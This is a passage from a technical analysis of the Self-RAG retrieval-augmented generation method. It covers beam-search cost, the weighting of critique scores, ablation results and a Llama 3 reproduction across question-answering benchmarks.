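The algorithm rates usefulness for every candidate segment, but the training labels for usefulness describe whole answers. When Asai and colleagues built the training data, the critic added the IsUse token only after the last segment, so the generator learned to emit it there. In an example from Wen Jin's log, the model answered a question about when overfitting occurs with two sentences from one passage. It emitted "fully supported" and "continue" after the first sentence, and gave a usefulness grade only after the second.

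The program therefore needs a usefulness score at points where the model would not normally produce one. It could normalise the small probabilities that the five grades have there, but this hides how unlikely those tokens were. The model was not trained to grade unfinished answers, so the score may mean very little. The score may also penalise a good opening sentence for leaving out what the next sentence would say.

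Alternatively, the program could count usefulness only when the model emits the token, and otherwise set the usefulness score to zero. This favours stopping early. If two candidates score equally on everything else, one that ends the answer with a grade of 5 scores 0.5 points higher than one that continues, which is more than twice the gap between A and B.

A rule that matched the labels more closely would leave the usefulness score out of the search and use it only once, to rank the finished answers. Leaving it out would do little harm to the search, since the score has no clear meaning for an unfinished answer.

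### Short answers and multiple choice

Most of these complications disappear for short answers. Asai and colleagues usually retrieve only once for such tasks, and their script loads passages retrieved beforehand. The model generates a complete answer from each passage, so the program can score the K answers and return the best one without a beam search. The usefulness token also appears where the model learned to put it. The published commands use ten passages for PopQA and five each for PubHealth and ARC-Challenge.

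LlamaIndex, a software library for building retrieval systems, includes a simplified version for short answers. It scores each candidate as s_rel + s_sup + 0.5 × s_use, leaving out the segment probability. In the example above, A scores 2.025 and B scores 2.04, so this version would return B, whereas the full formula picks A. It also has no retrieval threshold. The model first writes an answer without passages, and the program retrieves only if the Retrieve = yes token appears in that text. On the factual questions in RetrievalQA, a model left to emit this token itself almost never did, so users of the simplified version should check how often it retrieves.

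*OneGen* (2024), which introduced a method for generating and retrieving with one model, ran Self-RAG with one to five passages and found that results on PopQA and TriviaQA improved as the number grew. Lower-ranked passages are usually worse, so choosing among five at random would probably have done worse than always taking the first. The improvement is therefore good evidence that choosing by score gives better answers on these two datasets, despite the errors that come with choosing a maximum.

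For PubHealth and ARC-Challenge, where the model must pick from a fixed list of options, Asai and colleagues add up the scores of all the candidates that give the same option instead of taking the single best candidate. Suppose one passage leads to "true" with a score of 2.5, and two others lead to "false" with scores of 1.6 and 1.5. Taking the best candidate would give "true", but adding the scores gives "false", by 3.1 to 2.5.

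Adding the scores this way can reduce the damage from one misleading passage with a high score, but bad passages also raise an answer's total because their scores are usually above zero. Suppose one relevant passage leads to "true" with values of 0.90, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.90, for a score of 3.20. Three irrelevant passages lead to "false", each with values of 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.20, for a score of 1.10. Their total is 3.30, so "false" is selected. Most of that total comes from the segment probability, which is high for a one-word answer whatever the passage contains. Discarding irrelevant passages before adding the scores would prevent this.

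Including the scores of answers generated from irrelevant passages isn't always harmful, though. The model produces these answers mostly from memory, so adding their scores gives memory more influence. That could help on PubHealth, where retrieved passages lowered the accuracy of several ordinary models.

### What the search costs

The first round starts from one empty answer and produces K candidates. Every later round starts from B partial answers and produces B × K. For a maximum depth of T segments, the total is

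N = K + (T − 1) × B × K

The released commands for long answers use K = 5, B = 2 and T = 7, which gives at most 5 + 6 × 10 = 65 candidate segments, with fewer if some answers end earlier. The default depth of 6 gives at most 55. The returned answer contains at most seven segments, so a search that generates all 65 discards at least 58. Following every possible path would take far more computation, because it would generate 5^7 = 78,125 complete answers.

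If each segment has 30 tokens, the model writes 1,950 tokens to produce a 210-token answer. It also reads a passage for each candidate, which adds about 6,500 tokens if passages have roughly 100 tokens each. An ordinary system reads five passages once, or about 500 tokens. In total, the model processes about twelve times as many tokens as the ordinary system, not counting the request and the earlier text, which candidates with the same beginning can share.

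The delay need not grow as much. The candidates within a round do not depend on each other, so a graphics processor can generate all five or ten at once. The rounds must run in order, because the program has to choose the survivors before extending them, and each round lasts as long as its longest candidate. With enough spare capacity, the 65 candidates take seven rounds of about 30 token steps each, the same 210 steps as a plain answer. LlamaIndex's version instead processes the passages one after another, so five passages take five consecutive generations, plus one for the initial draft.

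If the retriever runs a new query for every partial answer, seven rounds need 1 + 6 × 2 = 13 searches. The released commands for long answers avoid these repeated searches by using passages fetched in advance, and the ASQA results use five passages supplied with the benchmark. Those results therefore show how well Self-RAG chooses among a fixed set of passages, not how well it retrieves new ones after each sentence. Reusing the same passages also makes repetition more likely, since no term in the formula directly penalises a sentence for restating an earlier one.

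Measured times fit the idea that running candidates in parallel avoids much of the delay from the extra computation. *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) estimated that Self-RAG needs one to five times as much computation per token as plain retrieval, with the upper figure corresponding to five passages. But generating an answer to a PopQA question took only about twice as long, 0.741 seconds against 0.363. These are rough estimates and exclude the search itself. The relative gap was smaller in *StitchRAG* (2026), where Self-RAG averaged 8.08 seconds and plain retrieval 7.24 on 100 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require several facts. A system that alternates between searching and reasoning took 24.66 seconds.

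Answer length also affects speed. *Speculative RAG* (2024) attributes Self-RAG's longer delays partly to its longer answers, which include the reflection tokens, and partly to the work of selecting evidence. *SGIC* (2025) tested its own system, which drafts an answer and then revises it. The system ran at 210% of Self-RAG's speed on HotpotQA but only 90% on Natural Questions, where Self-RAG writes shorter answers.

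All of these timings come from short-answer datasets, so they are limited evidence of how long a search with 65 candidates would take. They also matter less to a busy service, where a round of ten candidates takes up processor capacity that could have served several other users, even if the user who asked the question notices hardly any delay. Reducing the beam width to 1 would cut the total from 65 candidates to 35, but the search could no longer recover from a poor first choice. Reducing the number of passages to three would cut the total to 39, but it would raise the risk that none of them contains the answer.

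## Setting the weights on relevance, support and usefulness

The three weights determine which of the search's candidates the program keeps. The program multiplies each critique score by its weight and adds the result to the candidate's ranking total, so the ratio between two weights sets how much of one score offsets a loss in the other. At the default weights (1.0 for relevance, 1.0 for support and 0.5 for usefulness), a candidate that scores 0.10 lower on support can make up for it by scoring 0.10 higher on relevance or segment probability, or 0.20 higher on usefulness.

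The rate is easier to judge in usefulness grades. One grade changes the usefulness score by 0.5, so the loss of support that cancels a gain of one grade is

0.5 × w_use / w_sup

At the default weights, a one-grade gain in usefulness offsets a 0.25 drop in support, such as from 0.95 to 0.70. Raising w_sup to 2 halves that drop to 0.125.

The default weights give all three critique scores the same range of one point, but the scores may not have equal influence. If a model grades almost every sentence 4 or 5, usefulness scores stay between 0.5 and 1 and can change the total by at most 0.25. Multiplying a score's weight by the typical gap between candidates on that score shows how much it counts.

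### When one candidate overtakes another

In the A/B/C example used to explain the ranking formula, A leads B by 0.20 on segment probability, 0.05 on relevance and 0.35 on usefulness, while B leads by 0.24 on support. With the other two weights at their defaults,

f(A) − f(B) = 0.20 + 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.35 − 0.24 × w_sup = 0.425 − 0.24 × w_sup

A leads B by 0.185 at the default w_sup of 1. B overtakes A once w_sup passes about 1.77, which is A's lead on everything else (0.425) divided by its deficit in support (0.24). The same calculation gives the crossover for any pair of candidates.

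The crossover moves when the other weights change:

| w_rel | w_sup | w_use | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.625 | 2.44 | 1.40 | A |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 3.325 | 3.38 | 1.50 | B |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.24 | 1.00 | A |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 2.60 | 2.71 | 1.05 | B |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.975 | 0.60 | 1.10 | C |

Ignoring usefulness leaves A ahead by 0.01 but lowers the crossover for w_sup from 1.77 to 1.04. C, the fluent sentence from an irrelevant passage, wins in the last row because the score there does not penalise it for using that passage.

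For a short answer, moving the weight past the crossover at 1.77 changes the output immediately. In a long answer with a beam width of 2, the program keeps both A and B whether the weight is above or below 1.77, so the new weight matters only when the program compares their continuations.

### What the weights cannot change

Changing a weight can alter the ranking only if the candidates differ on the score it multiplies. If all five candidates have a support score of 0.98, raising w_sup from 1 to 100 adds the same amount to each total and leaves their order unchanged.

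On PubHealth and ARC-Challenge, the program adds up the scores of all candidates that give the same option, so a weight can affect the result even when every candidate has the same score for it. Suppose one passage leads to "true" and two lead to "false", and all three candidates have a usefulness score of 0.8. Raising w_use by 1 adds 0.8 to the total for "true" and 1.6 to the total for "false", which favours the more common answer. Similarly, if the program sums scores over the segments of a long answer, raising w_use favours longer answers.

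The weights also can only select from sentences the model has already written. A very high w_sup picks the best-supported of the five candidates, even if none is well supported. Raising w_sup past the last crossover has no further effect. In long answers, the weights do affect the writing indirectly, because choosing a different first sentence changes what the model writes next.

When the program skips retrieval, the model writes only one continuation, so the weights have no alternatives to rank. It therefore makes sense to tune them in always-retrieve mode, where changing the threshold has no effect. This mode also has the practical advantage of not relying on the retrieval ratio. Islam and colleagues report that Self-RAG's released code computes that ratio from log-probabilities, as the RetrievalQA results suggested.

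Raising all three weights together still changes the balance, because the segment probability has a fixed weight of 1. Multiplying every default weight by k changes A's lead over B to 0.20 − 0.015k. The lead disappears at k = 13.3, because B is slightly better on the critique scores alone and A ranks first only because of its fluency. Doubling all the weights to make the model "more careful" therefore mainly reduces the influence of fluency.

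Some candidates cannot win at any setting. Suppose three tie on everything except these two scores:

| Candidate | Support | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Y | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Z | 0.45 | 0.45 |

With equal weights of 1, X and Y each score 1.00 and Z scores 0.90. Shifting weight towards support helps X more than Z, and shifting it towards usefulness helps Y more than Z, so Z never ranks first. Yet a user might well prefer a sentence that is passable on both support and usefulness to one that fails badly on either. The Pareto front in *PFE-SELF-RAG* would keep Z, because neither X nor Y scores at least as high as Z on both.

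### Citation precision against fluency

Asai and colleagues tested the support weight, w_sup, on ASQA, the set of ambiguous questions that call for long answers with citations. With the 7-billion-parameter model, raising the weight increased citation precision and lowered MAUVE. The paper shows the sizes of these changes only in a small chart.

The Self-RAG paper explains this by noting that longer and more fluent answers tend to contain more claims that the citations do not fully support, as Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) also found in AI search engines. According to the Self-RAG project page, putting less weight on support lets the model write more freely, whether or not the passage backs up what it writes.

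The support score would favour sentences that make fewer claims. To see why, suppose each claim in a sentence has a 90% chance of being supported, independently of the others. The sentence is fully supported if all its claims are, unsupported if none are, and partially supported otherwise.

| Claims in the sentence | Chance of full support | Support score | Expected supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
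| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 4.5 |

The claims are equally reliable in all three sentences, but the longest sentence has the lowest support score even though it gives the reader five times as much supported information as the shortest. At the default weights, a usefulness advantage of about 0.4 of a grade would make up the difference between one claim and five. With w_sup at 3, it would take about 1.3 grades. Usefulness also does little to offset a low support score in the middle of a long answer, where the model was never trained to rate usefulness.

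The experiment does not show how much of the fall in MAUVE comes from shorter answers. Length also affects correctness on ASQA. Asai and colleagues noticed that Llama2-chat averaged nearly 100 tokens per answer, compared with 40 for ChatGPT, and that this inflated its correctness score, so they capped the ordinary models' answers at 100 tokens. A high w_sup could therefore reduce correctness as well as fluency, but the paper reports only citation precision and MAUVE for this experiment. Its introduction describes the trade-off as one between citation precision and completeness, but neither measure captures completeness.

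A system can cite well and still write fluently. In the main results, ChatGPT with retrieval scored 79.7 on MAUVE, which measures fluency, and 65.1 on citation precision, while the 7-billion-parameter Self-RAG scored 74.3 and 66.9. The two goals conflict when a program chooses from a few fixed candidate sentences, because the best-supported one is often not the most fluent. A model that writes better could supply candidates that are both well supported and fluent.

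*Grounded Decoding* (2026) tests a related control that changes the generated text directly. At every token, the program blends probabilities computed from the full context with probabilities conditioned on the retrieved text, using a grounding weight. This needs no reflection tokens but roughly doubles the decoding time per token. An adaptive version had the best factuality and citation scores among the decoding methods in the comparison, with MAUVE close to that of ordinary retrieval-augmented generation. A check of answer lengths and numbers of facts, which the ASQA experiment lacked, ruled out shorter or more cautious answers as the source of the gains. Results changed little over a broad range of weights, but very large weights tied the text too closely to the retrieved passages and could make answers less specific, especially for questions that need explanation beyond the retrieved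 facts.

### A high support weight or a filter

Users who want to keep out unsupported sentences can raise w_sup or discard candidates for which the model emits "no support". One example is the choice between B and D, the fluent but poorly supported candidate from the previous section. D's support score of 0.30 could come from probabilities of 0.20 for full support, 0.20 for partial support and 0.60 for none.

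| Rule | B | D | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default weights | 2.44 | 2.60 | D |
| w_sup = 2 | 3.38 | 2.90 | B |
| Filter, then default weights | 2.44 | discarded | B |

Both remedies work here, but the support weight works only because D's lead on the other scores is modest. A candidate can lead by up to one point on each of segment probability, relevance and usefulness, or three points in total. w_sup would therefore have to exceed 3 / 0.64, or about 4.7, to guarantee that B beats any rival with a support score of 0.30.

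A weight that high distorts comparisons between good sentences. One usefulness grade would then count only as much as 0.05 of support, so the program would rank a sentence with a support score of 0.96 above one with 0.90, even if the second were one grade more useful. A difference of 0.06 may be just noise in the model's scores. The filter would keep both sentences, since the model would not label either "no support", and the program would then compare them using the default weights.

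The filter has the opposite fault, because it treats a narrow "no support" judgment the same as a certain one. A program could instead discard candidates whose support score falls below a minimum, such as 0.4, and rank the rest with moderate weights. That would remove D but keep a sentence that scores 0.48, which the filter would reject. The minimum would need to be checked on the intended task.

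No rule based on the support score can correct a confident misjudgement. Self-RAG labelled its wrong answer about who wrote *The Lie* as fully supported, so a higher w_sup would only have increased that answer's lead over the other candidates.

### Weights on a new task

Adjustable weights let one trained model serve several purposes. A legal research tool could set w_sup to 2 and return B, while a writing assistant running the same model could lower w_sup to 0.3, raise w_use to 1 and return A by a wide margin. Changes to the weights take effect immediately, and a service could set different weights for each request.

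Setting the balance during training takes much more work than changing w_sup, which requires only a new ranking. *From Sufficiency to Reflection* (2025) trains a retrieval-augmented model by reinforcement learning, with separate rewards for the quality of its thinking, for judging whether the evidence is sufficient and for reflection. It compares four mixtures of these rewards, including equal weights of 0.3 and the chosen setting of 0.6 for thinking and 0.3 for the other two. Each mixture requires its own training run because it shapes what the model learns.

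The weights are easy to adjust, but a setting that works well on one task may not work well on another. The right weight depends partly on how accurate the judgement is, and that varies by subject. *Improving Medical Reasoning through Retrieval and Self-Reflection with Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2024) introduced Self-BioRAG, a biomedical version of Self-RAG, and compared the two systems' critics on medical material, using GPT-4's labels as the reference. The first row below shows the results Asai and colleagues reported for their critic on their own data.

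| Critic | Test data | Relevance | Support | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RAG, 7B | Original | 80.2% | 93.5% | 73.5% |
| Self-RAG, 7B | Biomedical | 88.5% | 69.9% | 78.2% |
| Self-BioRAG, 7B | Biomedical | 91.2% | 75.9% | 89.3% |
| Self-BioRAG, 13B | Biomedical | 91.8% | 77.2% | 91.2% |

Self-RAG's critic judged support much more accurately than relevance on the original data, but in medicine it judged relevance more accurately than support. A critic trained for medicine recovered only part of the lost accuracy on support.

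Suppose that support is yes-or-no, that half of all sentences are supported and that errors are equally common in both directions. If labels are 93.5% accurate, a sentence labelled as supported is 87 percentage points more likely to be supported than one labelled as unsupported (93.5 − 6.5). At 69.9% accuracy, the difference is only 40 points. By this measure the label is less than half as informative, which is a reason to set w_sup lower in medicine, although a medical user would probably want to raise it. These figures describe critics, and the generator's own judgements may be better or worse, but the difference is still a good reason not to copy a support weight from general questions to medical ones.

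### Later work on the weights

No published study appears to vary all three weights together or learn them from data. In the original work, Asai and colleagues' published commands leave the weights at their defaults for every task. Islam and colleagues used the same 1.0, 1.0 and 0.5 for both Open-RAG and Self-RAG, which keeps their comparison simple but does not show that these values suit either model.

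Some later variants changed the formula. *Learning to Retrieve and Reason on Knowledge Graph through Active Self-Reflection* (Zhang, Zhou and Yang, 2025) introduces ARG, which answers questions by following links in a database of facts. ARG replaces the support token with one for rationality, meaning whether a step in the chain of links makes sense. At each step, it discards candidates the model labels irrelevant, then keeps the three best. Its score multiplies relevance by rationality before adding, with fixed weights of 1 and 0.5.

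Like the geometric mean in *PFE-SELF-RAG*, a product falls sharply when either score is low, but it protects only against low scores in the terms being multiplied. If Self-RAG multiplied relevance by support and kept the rest of its formula, D would score 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.30 + 0.45 = 1.635 and B would score 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.94 + 0.20 = 1.446. D would still win, by slightly more than before, because fluency and usefulness are still added separately and now make up a larger share of the total.

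The versions that handle images add little evidence about the weights. *mR²AG* multiplies its ranking signals without weighting them. *Augmenting Multimodal LLMs with Self-Reflective Tokens for Knowledge-based Visual Question Answering* (2024) introduced ReflectiVA, which outperformed Self-RAG on questions about pictures in every setting tested. But in that comparison, Self-RAG received all the retrieved passages in a single prompt, so it had no separate candidates to rank using the weights. Self-RAG also cannot process images, which probably explains much of the gap.

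Weighted sums remain in use outside this family of models, and people still set them by hand. *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (2026) describes a question-answering system for a scientific facility that scores each draft as

s = 0.4 × relevance + 0.3 × grounding + 0.3 × completeness − 0.05 × n

where grounding plays much the same part as support, and n is the number of names in the answer that the system cannot verify in its database. The developers chose the weights from operational experience. If s falls below 0.4, the system searches again.

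Here too, high scores on some criteria can offset a failure on another. A draft with perfect relevance and completeness but no grounding scores 0.70, and it would need more than six unverifiable names to fall below 0.4. A separate self-critique step before this score may catch such drafts. Multiplying all the weights by the same number would change the system's decisions, because it compares s with a fixed threshold rather than only ranking drafts against each other.

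### Choosing weights from examples

Without published guidance, a user can work out suitable weights from a sample of real requests. A reviewer picks the better candidate in each pair, and each choice limits the weight. With the other weights at their defaults, preferring B to A requires w_sup to be above 1.77. Suppose that in a second pair the reviewer prefers the less supported sentence, which leads by 0.30 on everything else and trails by 0.10 on support. That choice requires w_sup to be below 3, so any value between 1.77 and 3 fits both choices.

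With more pairs, some of the reviewer's choices will conflict, and the user can pick the weights that agree with the most choices. Frequent conflicts suggest that the reviewer cares about something the scores don't measure, such as completeness, or that a weighted sum is the wrong way to combine the scores.

As with the retrieval threshold, a program can test hundreds of settings on short answers using one set of stored scores, but long answers need a new search for each setting. Either way, the user should check the chosen weights on a fresh sample and measure answer length and completeness, because a high support weight can look successful just by making answers shorter and less complete.

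## How much of the gain comes from the settings

The RetrievalQA results suggested that Self-RAG's success depends heavily on its threshold. A broader claim, covering all the settings, is that Self-RAG beats other systems because its program retrieves often and tries several passages, and that the judgements the model learned add little.

Four things could give Self-RAG an advantage over an ordinary model:

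- its training data, which might improve any model, even without reflection tokens
- frequent retrieval, which depends on the threshold or the running mode
- several candidate answers, each written from a different passage
- the critique scores, which help the program choose among those candidates

The user controls how often the program retrieves and how many passages it tries, whereas the critique scores come from judgements learned in training. The effects of extra passages and critique scores are hard to separate, because extra passages help only if the program can pick a good one.

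### A model trained on the same data

To measure the effect of the training data, Asai and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on the same requests and answers, without the reflection tokens or the retrieved passages. They gave this model, Llama2-FT, retrieved passages only at test time. The table compares the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama2-FT, the original Llama 2 and Self-RAG, all using retrieval.

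| Task and measure | Llama 2 | Llama2-FT | Self-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, match accuracy | 38.2 | 48.7 | 54.9 |
| TriviaQA, match accuracy | 42.5 | 57.3 | 66.4 |
| PubHealth, accuracy | 30.0 | 64.3 | 72.4 |
| ARC-Challenge, accuracy | 48.0 | 65.8 | 67.3 |
| Biographies, FactScore | 78.0 | 78.2 | 81.2 |
| ASQA, correctness | 15.2 | 31.0 | 30.0 |
| ASQA, MAUVE | 32.0 | 51.2 | 74.3 |
| ASQA, citation precision | 2.9 | 5.0 | 66.9 |
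| ASQA, citation recall | 4.0 | 7.5 | 67.8 |

On the first four tasks, ordinary fine-tuning closed between 62% and 92% of the gap between Llama 2 and Self-RAG. This probably overstates the value of the particular data used. Llama 2 had not been trained to follow instructions, and it seems to have often failed to give a usable answer, since it scored 30.0% on true-or-false questions. Any reasonable instruction data would have fixed some of those failures.

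Self-RAG's remaining lead over Llama2-FT on these tasks is 1.5 to 9.1 points. Asai and colleagues conclude that the gains do not come from the training data alone, which holds for most of the table. But Llama2-FT never saw passages during training, so the lead combines the benefits of learning to use passages, generating several candidates, and scoring them with critiques.

Llama2-FT is also not always the strongest competitor. On TriviaQA, Self-RAG beat it by 9.1 points but beat Alpaca 7B with retrieval, which scored 64.1, by only 2.3.

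On ASQA, Self-RAG was slightly less correct than Llama2-FT but much better at citations. Much of that advantage arises because Self-RAG writes each sentence with one passage in its input, which the program can then attach as the citation. Llama2-FT has to write its own citation markers, and evidently did so badly. ChatGPT, which also writes its own markers, reached a citation precision of 65.1 and a recall of 76.6. A fairer test of Self-RAG's judgements would automatically attach a passage to each of Llama2-FT's sentences and then compare precision.

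An attached citation may not support its sentence. Asai and colleagues trained versions of Self-RAG on 5,000 to 150,000 examples and found that citation precision on ASQA generally rose with more data. All of these versions could attach citations automatically, so the improvement must come from something the model learned, such as staying closer to the passage or judging support better.

### Removing one part at a time

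Asai and colleagues also ran an ablation, removing parts of the system to see what each contributes. To save time, they trained the ablation models on 50,000 examples instead of 150,000. They tested on only 150 ASQA questions and left out the versions that might skip retrieval.

| Version | PopQA | PubHealth | ASQA correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Self-RAG | 45.5 | 73.5 | 32.1 |
| *Changes to training* | | | |
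| No retrieved passages | 43.6 | 67.8 | 31.0 |
| No critic | 42.6 | 72.0 | 18.1 |
| *Changes when running* | | | |
| No retrieval | 24.7 | 73.0 | – |
| Retrieve only if the model emits "yes" | 28.3 | 72.6 | – |
| Top passage only | 41.8 | 73.1 | 28.6 |
| Support score removed | 44.1 | 73.2 | 30.6 |

The PopQA column gives the clearest breakdown of the gain from retrieval:

| Step | PopQA | Gain |
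|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 24.7 | |
| Add the top passage | 41.8 | 17.1 |
| Add more passages, ranked without the support score | 44.1 | 2.3 |
| Add the support score | 45.5 | 1.4 |

The full system scored 20.8 points higher than no retrieval. Retrieving a single passage, which an ordinary retrieval-augmented system also does, accounted for 82% of that gain. Trying more passages and choosing among them added the remaining 3.7 points, which is the relevant figure for how much Self-RAG's search improves on ordinary retrieval.

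The threshold had a much larger effect than the search. When the program retrieved only if the model emitted Retrieve = yes, accuracy was 28.3%, which is 17% of the way from the no-retrieval score to the full system's. If retrieval helped those questions as much as it helped the average question, the model emitted that token for about one question in six. It did so even less often on RetrievalQA. Without a low threshold, Self-RAG would have scored lower on PopQA than every model that always retrieved, including the original Llama 2.

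The project page reports the same contrast in relative terms, with less retrieval reducing accuracy by 40% on PopQA but only 2% on PubHealth.

Asai and colleagues call the version that follows the Retrieve token "hard constraints". The ablation does not test their other hard constraint, the "no support" filter.

#### Why PubHealth is different

None of the changes to how Self-RAG runs lowered its PubHealth score by more than 0.9 points. The model scored 73.0% without retrieval, so frequent retrieval, extra candidates and critique scores together added only half a point.

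Training mattered more than the settings. The version trained without passages scored 5.7 points lower than the full system on this task, even though it probably received passages at test time, since its PopQA score is far above the score without retrieval. Passages made Alpaca and ChatGPT less accurate, so much of Self-RAG's advantage on the task may come from learning not to be misled by them. The version without the critic was trained with passages, like the full system, and came within 1.5 points of it without learning any reflection tokens.

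#### The fall on ASQA

Training without the critic lowered scores by 2.9 points on PopQA and 14.0 on ASQA. The reflection tokens may not account for all of this drop, because the two versions also trained on different passages. The critic helped to select the passages in the full system's training data, and some examples had no passage. The version without the critic always trained with the top search result, whether or not it was useful.

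The version trained without passages also had no reflection tokens, yet it scored 31.0 on ASQA, so the missing tokens alone cannot explain the fall to 18.1. Always training on a single passage may have taught the model to give one answer, while ASQA gives higher scores to answers that cover several meanings of a question. Testing this would require training a model on the passages the critic chose, with the tokens removed.

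#### How far to trust the small differences

Removing the support score lowered results by 1.4 points on PopQA and 1.5 on ASQA. If the change altered the result on 10% of PopQA's 1,399 questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.85 points, so a true effect is likely but not certain. The ASQA test used only 150 questions, so each result probably has a standard error of around three points. The 14-point drop is too large to be noise, but the 1.5-point drop could easily be.

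Removing one score at a time can also understate how much the scores matter together. In the A/B/C example, C is the fluent sentence from an irrelevant passage:

| Scores used | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.625 | 2.44 | 1.40 | A |
| Without support | 1.925 | 1.50 | 1.30 | A |
| Without relevance | 1.675 | 1.54 | 1.20 | A |
| Without either | 0.975 | 0.60 | 1.10 | C |

Removing either score alone leaves the winner unchanged, because the other still counts against C. An ablation that removed one score at a time would therefore make each look useless. Likewise, the 1.4-point loss on PopQA measures only what the support score adds to the others, and the critique scores together may contribute more.

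#### More training data widened the lead

The version trained without passages appears to be Llama2-FT on a third of the data. Comparing the two sizes shows how Self-RAG's PopQA lead grew:

| Training examples | Without passages or tokens | Self-RAG | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 43.6 | 45.5 | 1.9 |
| 150,000 | 48.7 | 54.9 | 6.2 |

Asai and colleagues also found that Llama2-FT improved less than Self-RAG when they increased the training data from 50,000 to 150,000 examples. If the inference settings and passages were the same at both sizes, they cannot explain why Self-RAG's lead tripled. This is some of the best evidence in the original work that learned abilities matter. It also means that the ablation may underestimate the value of the critique scores in the final model, which was trained on three times as much data.

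### A reproduction with Llama 3

Zhang and colleagues provided a closer comparison in *RAGLAB*. They trained two versions of each Llama 3 model on Self-RAG's data, one with the special tokens and one without. Ordinary retrieval and the other methods used the version without the tokens as their generator. All the tests used the same retriever and 2018 copy of Wikipedia, with 500 questions from each dataset.

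The Self-RAG runs kept a threshold of 0.2, a beam width of 2 and the default weights. Most tasks used ten passages, while ASQA and biographies used five. The tables below add MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require reasoning steps that the question doesn't state. "Ordinary" means the model trained without special tokens. Scores are accuracy, except for FactScore on biographies and correctness on ASQA.

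With 8 billion parameters:

| Dataset | Ordinary, no retrieval | Ordinary, retrieval | Self-RAG, always | Self-RAG, adaptive | Self-RAG, never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 25.6 | 38.8 | 38.0 | 35.6 | 14.8 |
| TriviaQA | 68.0 | 64.8 | 61.8 | 56.4 | 31.4 |
| HotpotQA | 20.6 | 28.2 | 23.0 | 21.0 | 11.2 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 24.8 | 18.0 | 18.6 | 20.4 | 21.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 77.4 | 69.2 | 58.6 | 58.0 | 58.0 |
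| MMLU | 58.0 | 50.8 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 39.6 |
| PubHealth | 76.0 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 68.4 |
| StrategyQA | 56.4 | 58.2 | 48.0 | 46.4 | 47.2 |
| Biographies | 55.1 | 83.7 | 70.6 | 67.0 | 29.0 |
| ASQA | 25.4 | 23.8 | 32.3 | 23.6 | 7.6 |

With 70 billion parameters:

| Dataset | Ordinary, no retrieval | Ordinary, retrieval | Self-RAG, always | Self-RAG, adaptive | Self-RAG, never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
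| PopQA | 25.6 | 39.6 | 45.2 | 48.8 | 30.0 |
| TriviaQA | 76.4 | 73.6 | 77.6 | 77.4 | 76.6 |
| HotpotQA | 27.8 | 33.8 | 40.6 | 40.6 | 30.8 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 28.2 | 28.2 | 38.0 | 38.2 | 31.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 90.4 | 89.4 | 89.4 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| MMLU | 73.4 | 70.6 | 72.8 | 72.4 | 72.6 |
| PubHealth | 77.2 | 75.2 | 79.4 | 79.4 | 80.4 |
| StrategyQA | 70.6 | 63.6 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 69.4 |
| Biographies | 70.5 | 84.8 | 84.0 | 77.1 | 65.0 |
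| ASQA | 32.0 | 27.6 | 46.0 | 39.8 | 30.0 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the 70-billion-parameter Self-RAG significantly surpassed the other methods but the 8-billion-parameter version did not. The smaller model did worse than this suggests. Even when it always retrieved, it scored lower than ordinary retrieval on seven of the ten datasets and averaged 4.4 points lower across all ten. The larger model scored higher than ordinary retrieval on eight datasets, tied on one and scored lower on one, with an average lead of 5.5 points.

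#### What went wrong with the smaller model

Without any passages, the smaller model scored 31.4% on TriviaQA, compared with 68.0% for the ordinary model trained on the same data. On ARC-Challenge the scores were 58.0% and 77.4%. Poor choices among passages cannot have caused these gaps, because the smaller model had no passages to choose from.

The Llama 3 version also scored lower on most tasks than the original Self-RAG, although Llama 3 is a stronger base than Llama 2. On ARC-Challenge, for example, it reached 58.6%, compared with 67.3% for the original. The new training or answer format probably hurt its performance, so these results are weak evidence against the method.

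The two Llama 3 models differ in training method as well as size. Zhang and colleagues updated all the weights of the smaller one but trained the larger one with QLoRA, which freezes a compressed copy of the model and trains a small set of added weights. QLoRA may have preserved more of the larger model's existing knowledge, so the results do not establish that Self-RAG needs a large model.

#### The running mode can decide the winner

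On ASQA, the smaller Self-RAG model scored 8.5 points above ordinary retrieval in always-retrieve mode and 0.2 points below it in adaptive mode, with the same weights and search. Switching the larger model from always-retrieve to adaptive mode lowered the FactScore of its biographies by 6.9 points, more than its average lead over ordinary retrieval.

The larger model scored 3.6 points higher on PopQA in adaptive mode than when it always retrieved. With 500 questions, the difference could be partly chance, but it suggests that PopQA passages sometimes mislead even a model with critique scores.

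The same threshold seems to have had very different effects across tasks. On ARC-Challenge, adaptive mode gave the same accuracy and F1 as no retrieval at both model sizes, which suggests that the program almost never retrieved. On PubHealth, adaptive mode matched constant retrieval. This fits the earlier evidence that the Retrieve token depends mainly on the type of task.

### Match accuracy and answer length

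The choice of measure affects the larger model's lead as well. On TriviaQA:

| System, 70 billion parameters | Match accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 73.6 | 74.2 |
| Self-RAG, adaptive | 77.4 | 43.1 |

Self-RAG led by 3.8 points on match accuracy but trailed by 31.1 on F1. Longer answers could produce this gap. As a rough estimate, if every correct answer contained the whole reference and every wrong answer had an F1 of zero, the average F1 of a correct answer would be 43.1 / 77.4 = 0.56. That corresponds to about 2.6 answer words per reference word, or around five words for a two-word name.

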